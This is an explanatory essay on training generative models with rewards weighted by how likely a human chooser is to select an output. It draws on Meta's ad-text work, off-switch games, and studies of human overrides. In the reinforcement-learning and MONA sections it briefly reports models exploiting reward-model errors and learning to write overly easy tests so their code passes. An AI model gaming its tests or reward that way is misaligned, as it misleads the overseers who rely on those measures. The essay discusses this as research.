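# Weighting a Learned Reward by the Chance That a Person Selects the Output

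## How these systems work and where the proposal comes from

Weighting a reward by the chance of selection is a proposed method of training generative models whose outputs a person must approve before they have any effect. The standard example is a program that drafts advertisements, where the public sees only the drafts that the advertiser picks. Developers have mostly trained such programs on results, such as how often people click on an advertisement. Under the proposal, training would also account for how likely the advertiser is to pick the text.

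A *candidate* is one output that the model proposes, and the candidates that appear on screen together form a *slate*. The *chooser* is the person who decides which candidates to use, and the *audience* is the people who receive them and whose behaviour is measured. In advertising, the usual measurement is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared. A candidate's outcome value, *v*, is the result it gets once delivered, and *p* is the probability that the chooser selects it. In its simplest form, the proposal is to train the model to raise *p* × *v* instead of *v*.

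The proposal comes from *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta. They trained a language model on click data to write advertising text and tested it with nearly 35,000 advertisers. They suggest the weighting in one sentence of their discussion of limitations. Following a single advertisement through their system helps explain why.

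### One advertisement, from draft to click

Meta's Text Generation feature is part of Ads Manager, the software businesses use to set up their Facebook advertisements. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with a bookshop that types a short text inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book. The model displays several rewordings, each in its own text box, and the advertiser ticks the ones worth using. In this example, the advertiser keeps the original and adds three rewordings, making four variations of the advertisement. An advertiser who dislikes the first set can press a button to get more rewordings, but can select at most five variations for delivery.

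Advertisers don't have to select any of the model's candidates. They can run their original text alone or write more variations by hand. Some edit a candidate before selecting it, and others rewrite their own text after reading the candidates. In that last case the model has influenced the advertisement even though none of its candidates ran, so whether a candidate was selected is only a rough record of what happened.

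Facebook's delivery system then shows the variations to users, favours the ones that perform better, and logs who clicks. So a candidate has to appeal to both the advertiser and Facebook users, who may want different things. The bookseller might reject a text because it promises a discount that the shop doesn't offer, or because it sounds nothing like the shop. Facebook users then don't see that text, though they might well have clicked on it.

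### Training a model to write for clicks

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against that reward model. Meta's system follows the same order but uses clicks instead of opinions as its preference data.

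The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects pairs of inputs and good responses and adjusts the model to make each successive word of the good response more probable. Meta used this method for its first Text Generation model, released in November 2023. The model started from Llama 2 Chat, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and learned to imitate rewritten advertisements that a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, had produced under instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". For a second version, Meta added rewrites by human contractors. The synthetic examples were more creative but more often contained invented details, the human ones were often of higher quality but less varied, and neither kind included information about whether people click.

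For that, Jiang and colleagues needed a *reward model*, a second model that scores texts. They trained it on records from an older Meta feature that lets advertisers submit several hand-written texts for one advertisement. Because the image, title and targeting stay the same, a difference in CTR between two versions should come from the text. This attribution is not certain, because the older feature also optimizes delivery toward the better version, so the two texts may not have reached the same mix of people. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, paired versions that differed only in body text, and marked the one with the higher CTR as the winner. This gave about 7 million pairs. The pairs include only texts that advertisers had chosen to run, which can bias any estimate for texts they would have refused.

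To turn winners and losers into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. Let $x$ be the input and $r_\theta(x, y)$ the score that the reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to text $y$. If two texts written for the same input have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that the first outperforms the second is

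$$P(\text{first beats second}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. This quantity is small where the winner already leads clearly and large where the model has the order wrong. Only differences between scores enter the formula. One could add 100 to every score and nothing would change, so a score has no natural zero, which is why nobody can simply multiply it by *p*.

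The researchers also tried predicting each text's CTR directly, but the resulting model was worse than the pairwise model at telling similar texts apart. The pairwise model itself picked the winner in only about 57% of the pairs it had not seen in training, where guessing would give 50%.

Part of the reason must be that the labels are noisy. A text with a true CTR of 3% and 2,000 showings will get around 60 clicks, give or take about eight by chance, so two texts of nearly equal appeal will often finish in the wrong order. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, ran into the same problem in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. They trained separate models on click data from products with few, moderate and many page views, and tested all of them on well-measured pairs. Accuracy rose with page views, from 52.3% to 54.9%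 to 57.6%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities toward texts that score well. Jiang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the model can move in one update. The full objective was

$$\max_{\pi_\phi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathrm{length}(y) \Big].$$

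Here $\pi_\phi$ is the language model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible text. The average is over inputs $x$ from about 5.5 million human-written advertisements and the texts $y$ that the model writes in response. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model from which training starts. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The third term subtracts a small amount for every token (a word or piece of a word), because without it the model wrote advertisements that were too long. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the weights of the two penalties.

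The drift penalty is there because the reward model is fallible. As Lambert puts it, the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective", and a model trained to maximize it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors. This happened at Meta even with the penalty in place. The reward score kept rising, but after some number of training steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. To deal with this, the researchers chose which saved version of the model to keep by tracking scores from a separate reward model, trained on different data, and asking people to compare a small number of outputs.

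Jiang and colleagues called the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback, and the finished model AdLlama. Using clicks as a reward was not new. In their survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) trace the practice to Hughes and colleagues, who in 2019 rewarded a text generator according to its predicted CTR. Advertisers usually want sales, but Jiang and colleagues settled for clicks as a stand-in because purchases are so rare that a purchase rate is much noisier. No term in their objective refers to the advertiser, so a text that every bookseller would delete earns the same reward as one they would all accept if the reward model scores the two alike.

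### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States one of two models behind the same interface. AdLlama went to 17,217 of them and the second imitation model to the other 17,632. The advertisers created about 640,000 variations in total. For each advertiser, the researchers counted clicks and showings in Facebook's mobile feed. They included only advertisements that the advertiser created during the test and that asked for an immediate action, such as a click, a purchase or a sign-up.

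CTR was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group, rising from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.0296, where p is the statistical significance level, not the chance of selection). This estimate adjusts for each advertiser's earlier CTR, budget, industry and other characteristics, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a little under 1% to about 13%. Without those adjustments, total clicks divided by total showings gave 3.44% for AdLlama and 3.04% for the comparison group, a relative difference about twice as large (p = 0.0046). Clicks per advertiser rose, with no detectable change in the number of showings. It seems safe to conclude that AdLlama helped, but how much is less certain. The comparison was with another language model, so it doesn't show how either model performs against advertisers working alone.

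The other result is more relevant to selection. Advertisers in the AdLlama group created an average of 19.9 variations each, against 16.8 in the control group, an increase of 18.5% (p < 0.01). The number of advertisements stayed the same, so each had more variations. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers were more willing to use AdLlama's suggestions than the control model's.

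That is probably right, but a count of variations measures willingness only indirectly. The count can rise because people accept a larger share of the candidates they see, because they ask for more candidates, or because the candidates prompt them to write more versions by hand. The share of candidates that advertisers accepted would show whether they became more willing, but the researchers do not report it. The two results may also be connected. An advertisement with more variations gives the delivery system more to choose from, and some of the improvement in CTR could come from that alone, even if no single text is more appealing than before.

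### The proposal and what came after it

Jiang and colleagues list several limitations of their training. The model learned from one fixed batch of past data, so it could not try something new and learn from the result. It may sacrifice creativity for clicks or fail to match the tone an advertiser wants. The training also does not account for the fact that an advertiser has to select a text before it can reach any user. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could "weigh the CTR by the likelihood that the text is selected by advertisers", where CTR is the click-through rate.

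Some invented numbers show what this would change. Suppose the bookshop's slate contains a loud text about a prize draw that would get a CTR of 4%, and a quieter one that would get 3.5%. Training on outcomes prefers the loud text. But if booksellers select texts like the first one time in ten, and texts like the second six times in ten, the products are 0.4% and 2.1%, and the preference reverses by a wide margin. (The calculation credits a rejected candidate with nothing, although the bookseller's own text would run in its place and get clicks too.)

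Jiang and colleagues did not test this by training a model with the weight, nor did they estimate *p*. They also do not say whether "CTR" in that sentence means a measured rate or the reward model's score, which are quite different quantities. Their results make the weight seem less necessary than the argument alone suggests, because training on outcomes alone already coincided with more variations created. If optimizing for clicks had produced texts that advertisers strongly disliked, that number would probably have fallen. Advertisers may like the same texts their customers like, or the drift penalty may have kept the model close to ordinary advertising prose. Either way, advertisers could still be rejecting many individual candidates with good predicted CTRs, and an average over thousands of accounts would not reveal this.

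No published test of the proposal seems to have followed, though a company could easily have run one without publishing it. Later work on advertising text has taken other approaches. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) at Meta leave the language model untrained and steer it with a Bradley-Terry ranker trained on past randomized experiments. People review the candidate texts before launch, and a live experiment then finds the best one. The reviewers affect which texts enter the experiment, but the ranker learns only from engagement. In the main experiment, with 50 texts, the best machine-refined text drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human-written one. The ranker's highest-scoring text finished 43rd. This matters for the proposal because *p* × *v* can be no more reliable than the estimate of *v*.

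Companies outside Meta have added other information to the click signal. Chen and colleagues do use a weight in training, but it depends on how far a generated text beat the human-written one and on whether the same ordering appeared in a parallel group of users. *RELATE* (2026) combines text quality, diversity and conversion rate in one reward. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese search company Baidu, combines predicted CTR with quality checks for relevant knowledge and for consistency with the advertiser's web page. Baidu's advertisers authorize the platform to generate text in advance, and an automatic ranking stage decides which text appears, so there is little human selection for a probability to describe.

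*What to Edit Next* (2026) trains a model to suggest further edits to a picture during a conversation. One of its five rewards is a learned score for how likely the user is to select a suggestion. The other four concern the format, familiarity, length and variety of the text, so there is no separate measure of outcome. Leaving it out is easier to defend here because the person who chooses is also the audience.

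### Other settings with the same structure

Customer support is the case most similar to advertising. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb in which 40 support agents handled more than 5,000 cases with the help of a language model. For each case, the system showed the agent two suggested replies. The agent recorded which was better and by how much, whether they adopted it, and why. The agent is the chooser and the customer is the audience, and the outcome might be whether the reply solved the problem or how satisfied the customer was afterwards. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept only the adopted replies as training examples, which amounts to giving adopted replies a weight of one and all others a weight of zero.

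In code completion, a programming assistant suggests the next few lines, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. Programmers make this choice many times an hour, so records of selection accumulate quickly. Finding out whether the accepted code was any good can take weeks, because the outcome is known only when the code passes or fails its tests or a colleague has to rewrite it.

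Drug discovery is much slower. A generative model can propose thousands of molecules, but synthesis takes time and money, so a chemist picks a handful to make. A laboratory assay, which takes the place of the audience, then measures, for instance, how strongly each one binds to its target. The chemist's reasons for rejecting a molecule can also be quite different from a bookseller's, since nobody knows how to make some of the rejected molecules.

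## What a person's choice tells you that the outcome does not

Selections are useful in training for two reasons. First, a text that nobody delivers has no effect, however many clicks it might have earned. Second, an advertiser may reject a text for a flaw that the click-through rate doesn't reflect, such as a false claim, a legal risk or a tone that doesn't suit the brand.

The delivery reason holds even when the chooser has poor judgment. Suppose a bookseller never reads the candidates and always ticks the first box. We learn nothing about the texts from her choices, but the texts in the other boxes still reach no one. A developer using this reason needs to know how often people select a given kind of text, but doesn't need to know whether they are right to select it.

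The quality reason is a claim about particular people, and it needs evidence that it is true of them. If Facebook published a text that the bookseller had passed over only because she overlooked it, the text would do as well as its click-through rate suggests. But if she had rejected it because it promised a discount the shop doesn't offer, customers would click on it and then be angry. Her rejection is evidence against the text only when she has an objection that would still hold after publication, as this one would.

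Confusing the two reasons leads to two mistakes. One is to reject weighting by selection because of evidence that advertisers are bad at predicting clicks, even when the aim is to train on texts that will run. The other is to treat a high selection rate as proof that a text is accurate, even though people also select things they haven't checked.

### When a veto is worth having

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot should let a person switch it off. The robot aims to benefit the person but is uncertain how much its action would benefit them. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide. The same reasoning applies to any proposal that a person can block. The bookshop's equivalent options are to publish a text automatically, discard it, or put it on the slate.

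Let $U$ be the true benefit of the action to the person, with doing nothing counted as zero, and let $p(U)$ be the chance that the person allows an action with that benefit. The advantage of waiting, compared with the best the robot could do alone, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,p(U)\,U\,] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

The first term is the selection probability times the action's value, averaged over its possible values. The second is the value of deciding from the average alone, acting if the average benefit is positive and otherwise doing nothing. If the person allows exactly the actions that help, $\Delta$ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the action could either help or harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average.

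If the person's decision is instead unrelated to $U$, then $p$ is a constant and the first term becomes $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which can never exceed the second term. This is the case for the bookseller who always ticks the first box. Her veto still determines which text runs, but it is useless as a check on quality.

Most people fall somewhere in between, and invented numbers show where the veto stops helping. Suppose that 80 of every 100 candidates would each bring the bookshop a gain of 1. The other 20 promise a discount the shop doesn't offer, and each would cost 3 in complaints and refunds. The model can't tell the two kinds apart. Publishing all 100 texts brings 80 − 60 = 20, and a bookseller who catches every false promise brings 80. If she instead misjudges a share $e$ of both kinds, she publishes $80(1-e)$ good texts and $20e$ bad ones, for a total of

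$$80(1-e) - 60e = 80 - 140e.$$

This falls below 20 once $e$ exceeds 60/140, or about 43%. At that point she still blocks more than half of the false promises, but she also rejects so many good texts that the shop would do better to publish everything.

The tolerable error rate depends heavily on how good the model already is. In the table, the gain and cost stay the same while the number of good texts varies.

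| Good texts per 100 | Total if the shop publishes all | Total with a perfect veto | Error rate at which the veto stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 43% |
| 90 | 60 | 90 | 25% |
| 95 | 80 | 95 | 14% |
| 99 | 96 | 99 | 3% |

So a person whose veto was useful with an early version of a model may do harm with a later one, even if they are just as careful as before.

The total also depends on which mistakes people make. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, people make fewer errors when more is at stake, with $p(U) = 1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$ and a larger $\beta$ for a more erratic person. With $\beta = 1$ and the original 80 good texts, the bookseller selects about 73% of the good texts and only 5% of the bad ones. She misjudges roughly 22 texts in 100, and the total is about 56. If she made the same number of errors but was equally likely to misjudge good and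 bad texts, the total would be about 49.

If $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\,p'(U)\,] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $p'(U)$ is the slope of the selection probability, or how much the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person reverses the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a person whose decisions follow value, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is the loss those reversals would cause if they happened at random. An overall acceptance rate does not determine the slope, because two advertisers can each select 60% of what they see even if one picks the better texts and the other picks whatever comes first.

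*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the normal distribution and the smooth error curve are convenient rather than realistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's best action depends on just five statistics.

A more serious limitation is that the original game assumes the person has all the information the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old version is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while code for the new version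 is worth −5 on the old system and +5 on the new one.

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking, since the worst that code can do is fail harmlessly, and asks only about new code. This is worth 1.75, even though the person makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side has all the useful information the other side has, it can safely decide alone.

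Advertising looks more like the divided case. The bookseller knows whether the discount exists, and the reward model contains patterns from millions of comparisons she has never seen. A rule that always defers to one of them will waste information the other has. The game also assumes that asking takes no time or effort and that both sides have the same goal. Neither assumption quite holds for a busy advertiser on a commercial platform.

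### What support operators can see

Customer support offers good evidence that choosers can have information the model lacks. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) studied 2,760 past replies by human operators to questions about a referral programme. A language model split the replies into 8,680 factual claims and checked each one against the documents and customer records available to the company's automated agent. It found full support for 74.8% of them. About half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the agent's tools. The others concerned general rules absent from the agent's knowledge base, or questions of procedure, such as whether the company could reconsider a decision.

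A claim without support in the agent's sources isn't necessarily wrong. A manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected. The automatic checker was also oversensitive by design. In a test on 100 examples, about a third of the claims it flagged did have support, and it missed a tenth of the claims that didn't. If those rates held for the whole set, the share of claims without support would be closer to 18% than 25%, which still leaves a model missing a lot of information.

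An operator who rejects a draft promising a bonus by Friday may therefore have seen in the customer's file that no bonus is due. This is an inference, because Stoianov and colleagues examined what operators wrote, not which drafts they accepted. A selection probability estimated from the conversation and the draft can't include a fact that only the operator saw, only how often such facts turn up. If drafts with payment dates are often wrong, operators will often reject them, and the estimate will be low for all drafts with payment dates, including the correct ones. The model could learn from this to be careful about dates, but not which date is right.

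### People who overrule a score

When people can overrule a machine's prediction, the measured outcomes are mostly less favourable to human judgment. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. The post-test data covered about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Half of workers in these jobs leave within about three months, so the main outcome was how long a new worker stayed. Introducing the test increased this by about 25%.

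Their model of a manager is simple enough to use elsewhere. The manager values a candidate at $(1-k)a + kb$, where $a$ is what the worker is worth to the firm, $b$ is another quality the manager likes, and $k$ is the strength of that bias. Managers observe $b$ and get a private, imperfect signal of $a$. Well-informed and biased managers will both often overrule the test, so we can tell good judgment from bad by the results of those exceptions but not by their number alone.

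An exception means hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions as a share of the maximum possible in each applicant pool, and the average was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed 6 to 7% less time. Some passed-over applicants were hired later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

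The managers could have been choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in their data on hourly output, which covered about a quarter of the hires. Their main data problem is that they could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined appears to have overruled the test. Controls for the local labour market and the applicant pool reduce this problem but don't remove it. The work was also routine and individual, and the managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes, unlike an advertiser who sees a campaign's results every day.

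Bail hearings let researchers compare individual decision-makers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned judges almost at random, and some judges released far more defendants than others. Angelova and colleagues used these differences to estimate the missing outcomes, then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate.

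On average, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, though they were no more experienced than the others and overruled it about as often, for similar-looking defendants. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

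This spread is a problem for any single estimate of selection probability, because an average over all judges would mostly reflect people who added noise and would obscure the few who added information. The same could be true of advertisers. The difference doesn't matter for delivery, since a text stays off the page whether the rejection was careful or careless. But to judge quality, a developer would want to know whose rejections to learn from.

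Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached a different result in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw a risk assessment for a random subset of bail hearings. Seeing it did not significantly improve their accuracy, and following the assessment alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a crime. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a tool can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them. The Wisconsin tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, and its errors include the effects of that harshness. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed.

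In *Marketers' Intuitions about the Sales Effectiveness of Advertisements* (Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016), marketers judged which television advertisements had been effective at raising sales and did no better than chance. This isn't surprising if the differences in effectiveness are small, and even Meta's reward model was only a little better than guessing.

Stoianov and colleagues found a similar gap between how good responses look and how well they work. They trained one version of their support agent with an extra reward for matching the templates that operators use. An automated judge, calibrated against human annotators, preferred this version in 74.2% of non-tied comparisons. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the version without the extra reward. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations,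 compared with 0.9% for the other version.

However, most of this evidence concerns whether people can predict an outcome that researchers already measure. Using selections could improve quality because people may notice something the outcome measure misses. For example, an advertiser who is bad at guessing click-through rates can still reliably know whether the shop has a sale on. Of these studies, only the one on support operators comes close to testing that kind of knowledge, and its results favor the operators. It seems reasonable to discount selections as forecasts of clicks but take them seriously as evidence about facts the chooser is in a position to know.

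### Foresight in place of optimization

Another argument for using human judgment doesn't depend on people predicting outcomes better than a machine can. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks that take several steps, where ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step for everything that follows from it. This encourages a model to use its early steps to make the final measurement easier to pass. The paper's method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how useful it is likely to be later, so the actual later outcome doesn't affect the earlier step's reward.

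In one MONA experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the way the model wrote them, so it learns to write tests that are too easy. Under MONA, the overseer approves or disapproves of the tests on their own merits, and the model gains nothing later from writing easy ones. It earns less measured reward but does the intended task better.

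The overseer needs to recognise a sensible step but doesn't need to be brilliant at forecasting, because the danger comes from a model that finds strategies nobody would have approved. However, the model also can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate.

Weighting clicks by selection is a much weaker change. In *p* × *v*, the later outcome is still in the reward, and a text that wins clicks by exaggerating still benefits from them if advertisers let it through. The approval also comes from a different kind of person. A developer appoints MONA's overseer to judge whether a step serves the task, but an advertiser is choosing an advertisement for their own shop and has never agreed to mark a model's work. (Both methods also give a model a reason to win approval without deserving it, which raises problems of its own.)

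### Why a choice is not a measure of what is good

Even a careful choice combines what a person wants with what they expect to happen. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate this with a robot that has to reach treasure on a grid. A person compares two short paths, one of which heads left, away from the treasure. They might choose it because they believe the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. If the grid doesn't wrap around, a machine that treats the choice as evidence only of what the person wants will infer that they want something on the left.

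Marklund and Van Roy propose a model of choice that keeps the two parts separate. They score a partial path by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the value the person places on taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $V(s_T)$ is how well they expect things to go from the point where the path ends. The expectation is allowed to be wrong. They prove that a machine which fits both parts to the person's choices can still recover the person's goals, under two assumptions. Some reward function has to capture those goals, and the person has to prefer one partial path to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Common alternatives either leave out the person's expectations or assume that they are correct.

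This method doesn't transfer easily to an advertiser's tick. It separates goals from expectations by comparing many paths that pass through the same situations, whereas selecting a text is a single decision that reveals only their combined effect. Suppose the bookseller rejects every text with a joke in it. She may want the shop to sound serious, or she may think that jokes put customers off, and her selections would look the same either way. Click data can show that she is wrong only if her reason is a forecast about customers. If that forecast is wrong, a model that learned to avoid jokes from her selections would be copying her mistake.

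People's choices can also conflict with their own considered judgment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one that looks ahead. Such a person may impulsively keep scrolling through a feed that, on reflection, they would rather have left. A platform that treats all this activity as a sign of satisfaction can make its users worse off. The paper is about people who consume content, but an advertiser can be impulsive too. Someone finishing an advertisement late at night may tick three boxes to get it done, and might delete all three in the morning.

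The person who chooses the output is also not the person who receives it. In Hoffman and colleagues' formula, the quality $b$ that appeals only to the manager is a bias, because the firm is paying for $a$. In advertising, $b$ could be the tone of voice that the advertiser has spent years establishing, which the platform has no obvious right to correct. But $b$ could also be a wish to hide the delivery charge. The advertiser would approve an ad for either reason, but readers would object only to the hidden charge. Similarly, a support operator with a target for closed cases might prefer a reply that ends the conversation to one that solves the problem.

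An advertiser's selection can reflect the public's interests as well as the advertiser's own, and clicks are an imperfect measure of the public's interests. A click shows that a text attracted attention. Someone who clicks on the prize draw and finds that entry requires a subscription adds as much to the click-through rate as someone who finds a book they love. Support systems have the same problem, because a customer who gives up also closes the conversation. Stoianov and colleagues therefore counted repeat contacts within 48 hours as well as closed conversations. In their final test, repeat contacts fell from 34.1% to 28.9% while the share of conversations closed without an operator rose, which makes it less likely that the system was just sending people away. An advertising platform could similarly record who leaves the shop's page within seconds, though the bookseller might have known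 beforehand that they would leave.

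## Choosing the formula that combines selection and outcome

The product *p* × *v* leaves out the outcome when the advertiser rejects the text and runs something else. Including that outcome can change which candidate is best, and so can showing several candidates side by side.

### The gain over the advertiser's own text

Suppose the bookseller sees a single candidate. With probability $p$ she selects it, and it gets a CTR of $v$. Otherwise she runs her own text, which gets the fallback value $v_0$. The expected CTR is

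$$p\,v + (1-p)\,v_0 = v_0 + p\,(v - v_0).$$

She would have had $v_0$ without the model, so proposing the candidate gains her $p(v - v_0)$.

All candidates for one advertisement share the same $v_0$, so the gain and the expected CTR rank them in the same order. The plain product $pv$ is guaranteed to give that order only if $v_0$ is zero, meaning a rejection leaves nothing. That might be true of a tool that drafts reminder emails nobody would otherwise write, but it isn't true of Meta's tool, because the advertiser has typed a text before the model proposes anything. In drug discovery, too, a chemist who rejects one molecule usually makes another.

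Four invented candidates show how much this matters. The bookseller's own text gets 2.5%.

| Candidate | *p* | *v* | *p* × *v* | Gain over own text (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3% | 1.8% | +0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 5% | 1.0% | +0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 4% | 1.6% | +0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 2% | 1.6% | −0.4 |

B has the highest CTR, A has the highest product and C brings the largest gain. D has the same product as C, yet whenever the bookseller selects it, she replaces a better text with a worse one. If she became more likely to select D, its product would rise but she would lose more clicks.

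A near-copy of the bookseller's own text scores even higher under the product. If she accepts it 95% of the time and it gets the same 2.5%, its product is about 2.4%, well above those of all four candidates, even though it gains her nothing. Training on $pv$ therefore rewards a model for giving people back what they wrote.

As the fallback improves, riskier texts become worth proposing. Among A, B and C, A is best if the bookseller's own text gets less than 1%, C is best between 1% and 3%, and B is best between 3% and 5%. Above 5%, none of the three is worth proposing. The ranges are wide enough that C would still be best here if the estimate of $v_0$ were off by a few tenths of a percentage point.

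The formula can be inaccurate when its inputs are averages over many advertisers. Strictly, $v$ is the text's CTR among the advertisers who select it, and $v_0$ is the fallback among those who don't. Suppose that in half of all bookshops a prize-draw text has a 90% chance of selection and a CTR of 2%, and in the other half a 10% chance and a CTR of 4%. The overall averages are 50% and 3%, with a product of 1.5%. But the true average of $pv$ is only 1.1%, because the text has a lower CTR in the shops that are more likely to select it. A developer can avoid most of this error by estimating $p$ and $v$ for each kind of advertiser and multiplying them before averaging.

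### Effort and attention

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived a formula of the same shape for a person who either accepts a classifier's recommendation or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs $m$, and solving the problem alone costs $s$ in effort. If the classifier is right with probability $h$ and the person with probability $a$, the expected payoff is a constant plus

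$$P(\text{accept}) \times \big[(1+m)(h - a) + s\big].$$

The bracket for this setting is $v - v_0$, and it includes $s$ because accepting saves work. A bookseller who has already typed her text saves nothing by accepting another, but a support agent facing an empty reply box saves the work of writing a reply. A suggested reply might therefore be worth proposing even if it is no better than what the agent would have written.

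Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on this payoff instead of on accuracy. They used two types of classifier on four datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital), which made eight comparisons. The expected payoff, calculated from the classifier's own probabilities, rose in six comparisons, but the payoff from counting actual right and wrong decisions fell in all eight. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data showed the same mismatch, so a poor training algorithm can't be the whole explanation. Using the correct formula evidently doesn't guarantee a better result, at least when the probabilities that go into it are unreliable.

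Their training also stalled at first, which could happen with text generators too. They assumed that people accept a recommendation only above a certain confidence, so below that level a small improvement in the classifier changes nothing. Training worked once they started from a classifier that was already accurate. Similarly, if almost nobody selects a model's texts, $p$ is close to zero whatever $v$ is, so the model would learn little from $p(v - v_0)$ about writing texts that get clicks.

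Showing a candidate takes up the chooser's attention even if they reject it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, included this cost for GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. If the programmer accepts, they spend time editing the suggestion, and if not, they write the code themselves. Either way they spend time checking it and perhaps waiting for it to appear. Assuming that a rejected suggestion doesn't change how long the writing takes, the time saved is

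$$p \times (\text{writing time} - \text{editing time}) - \text{checking time} - \text{waiting time}.$$

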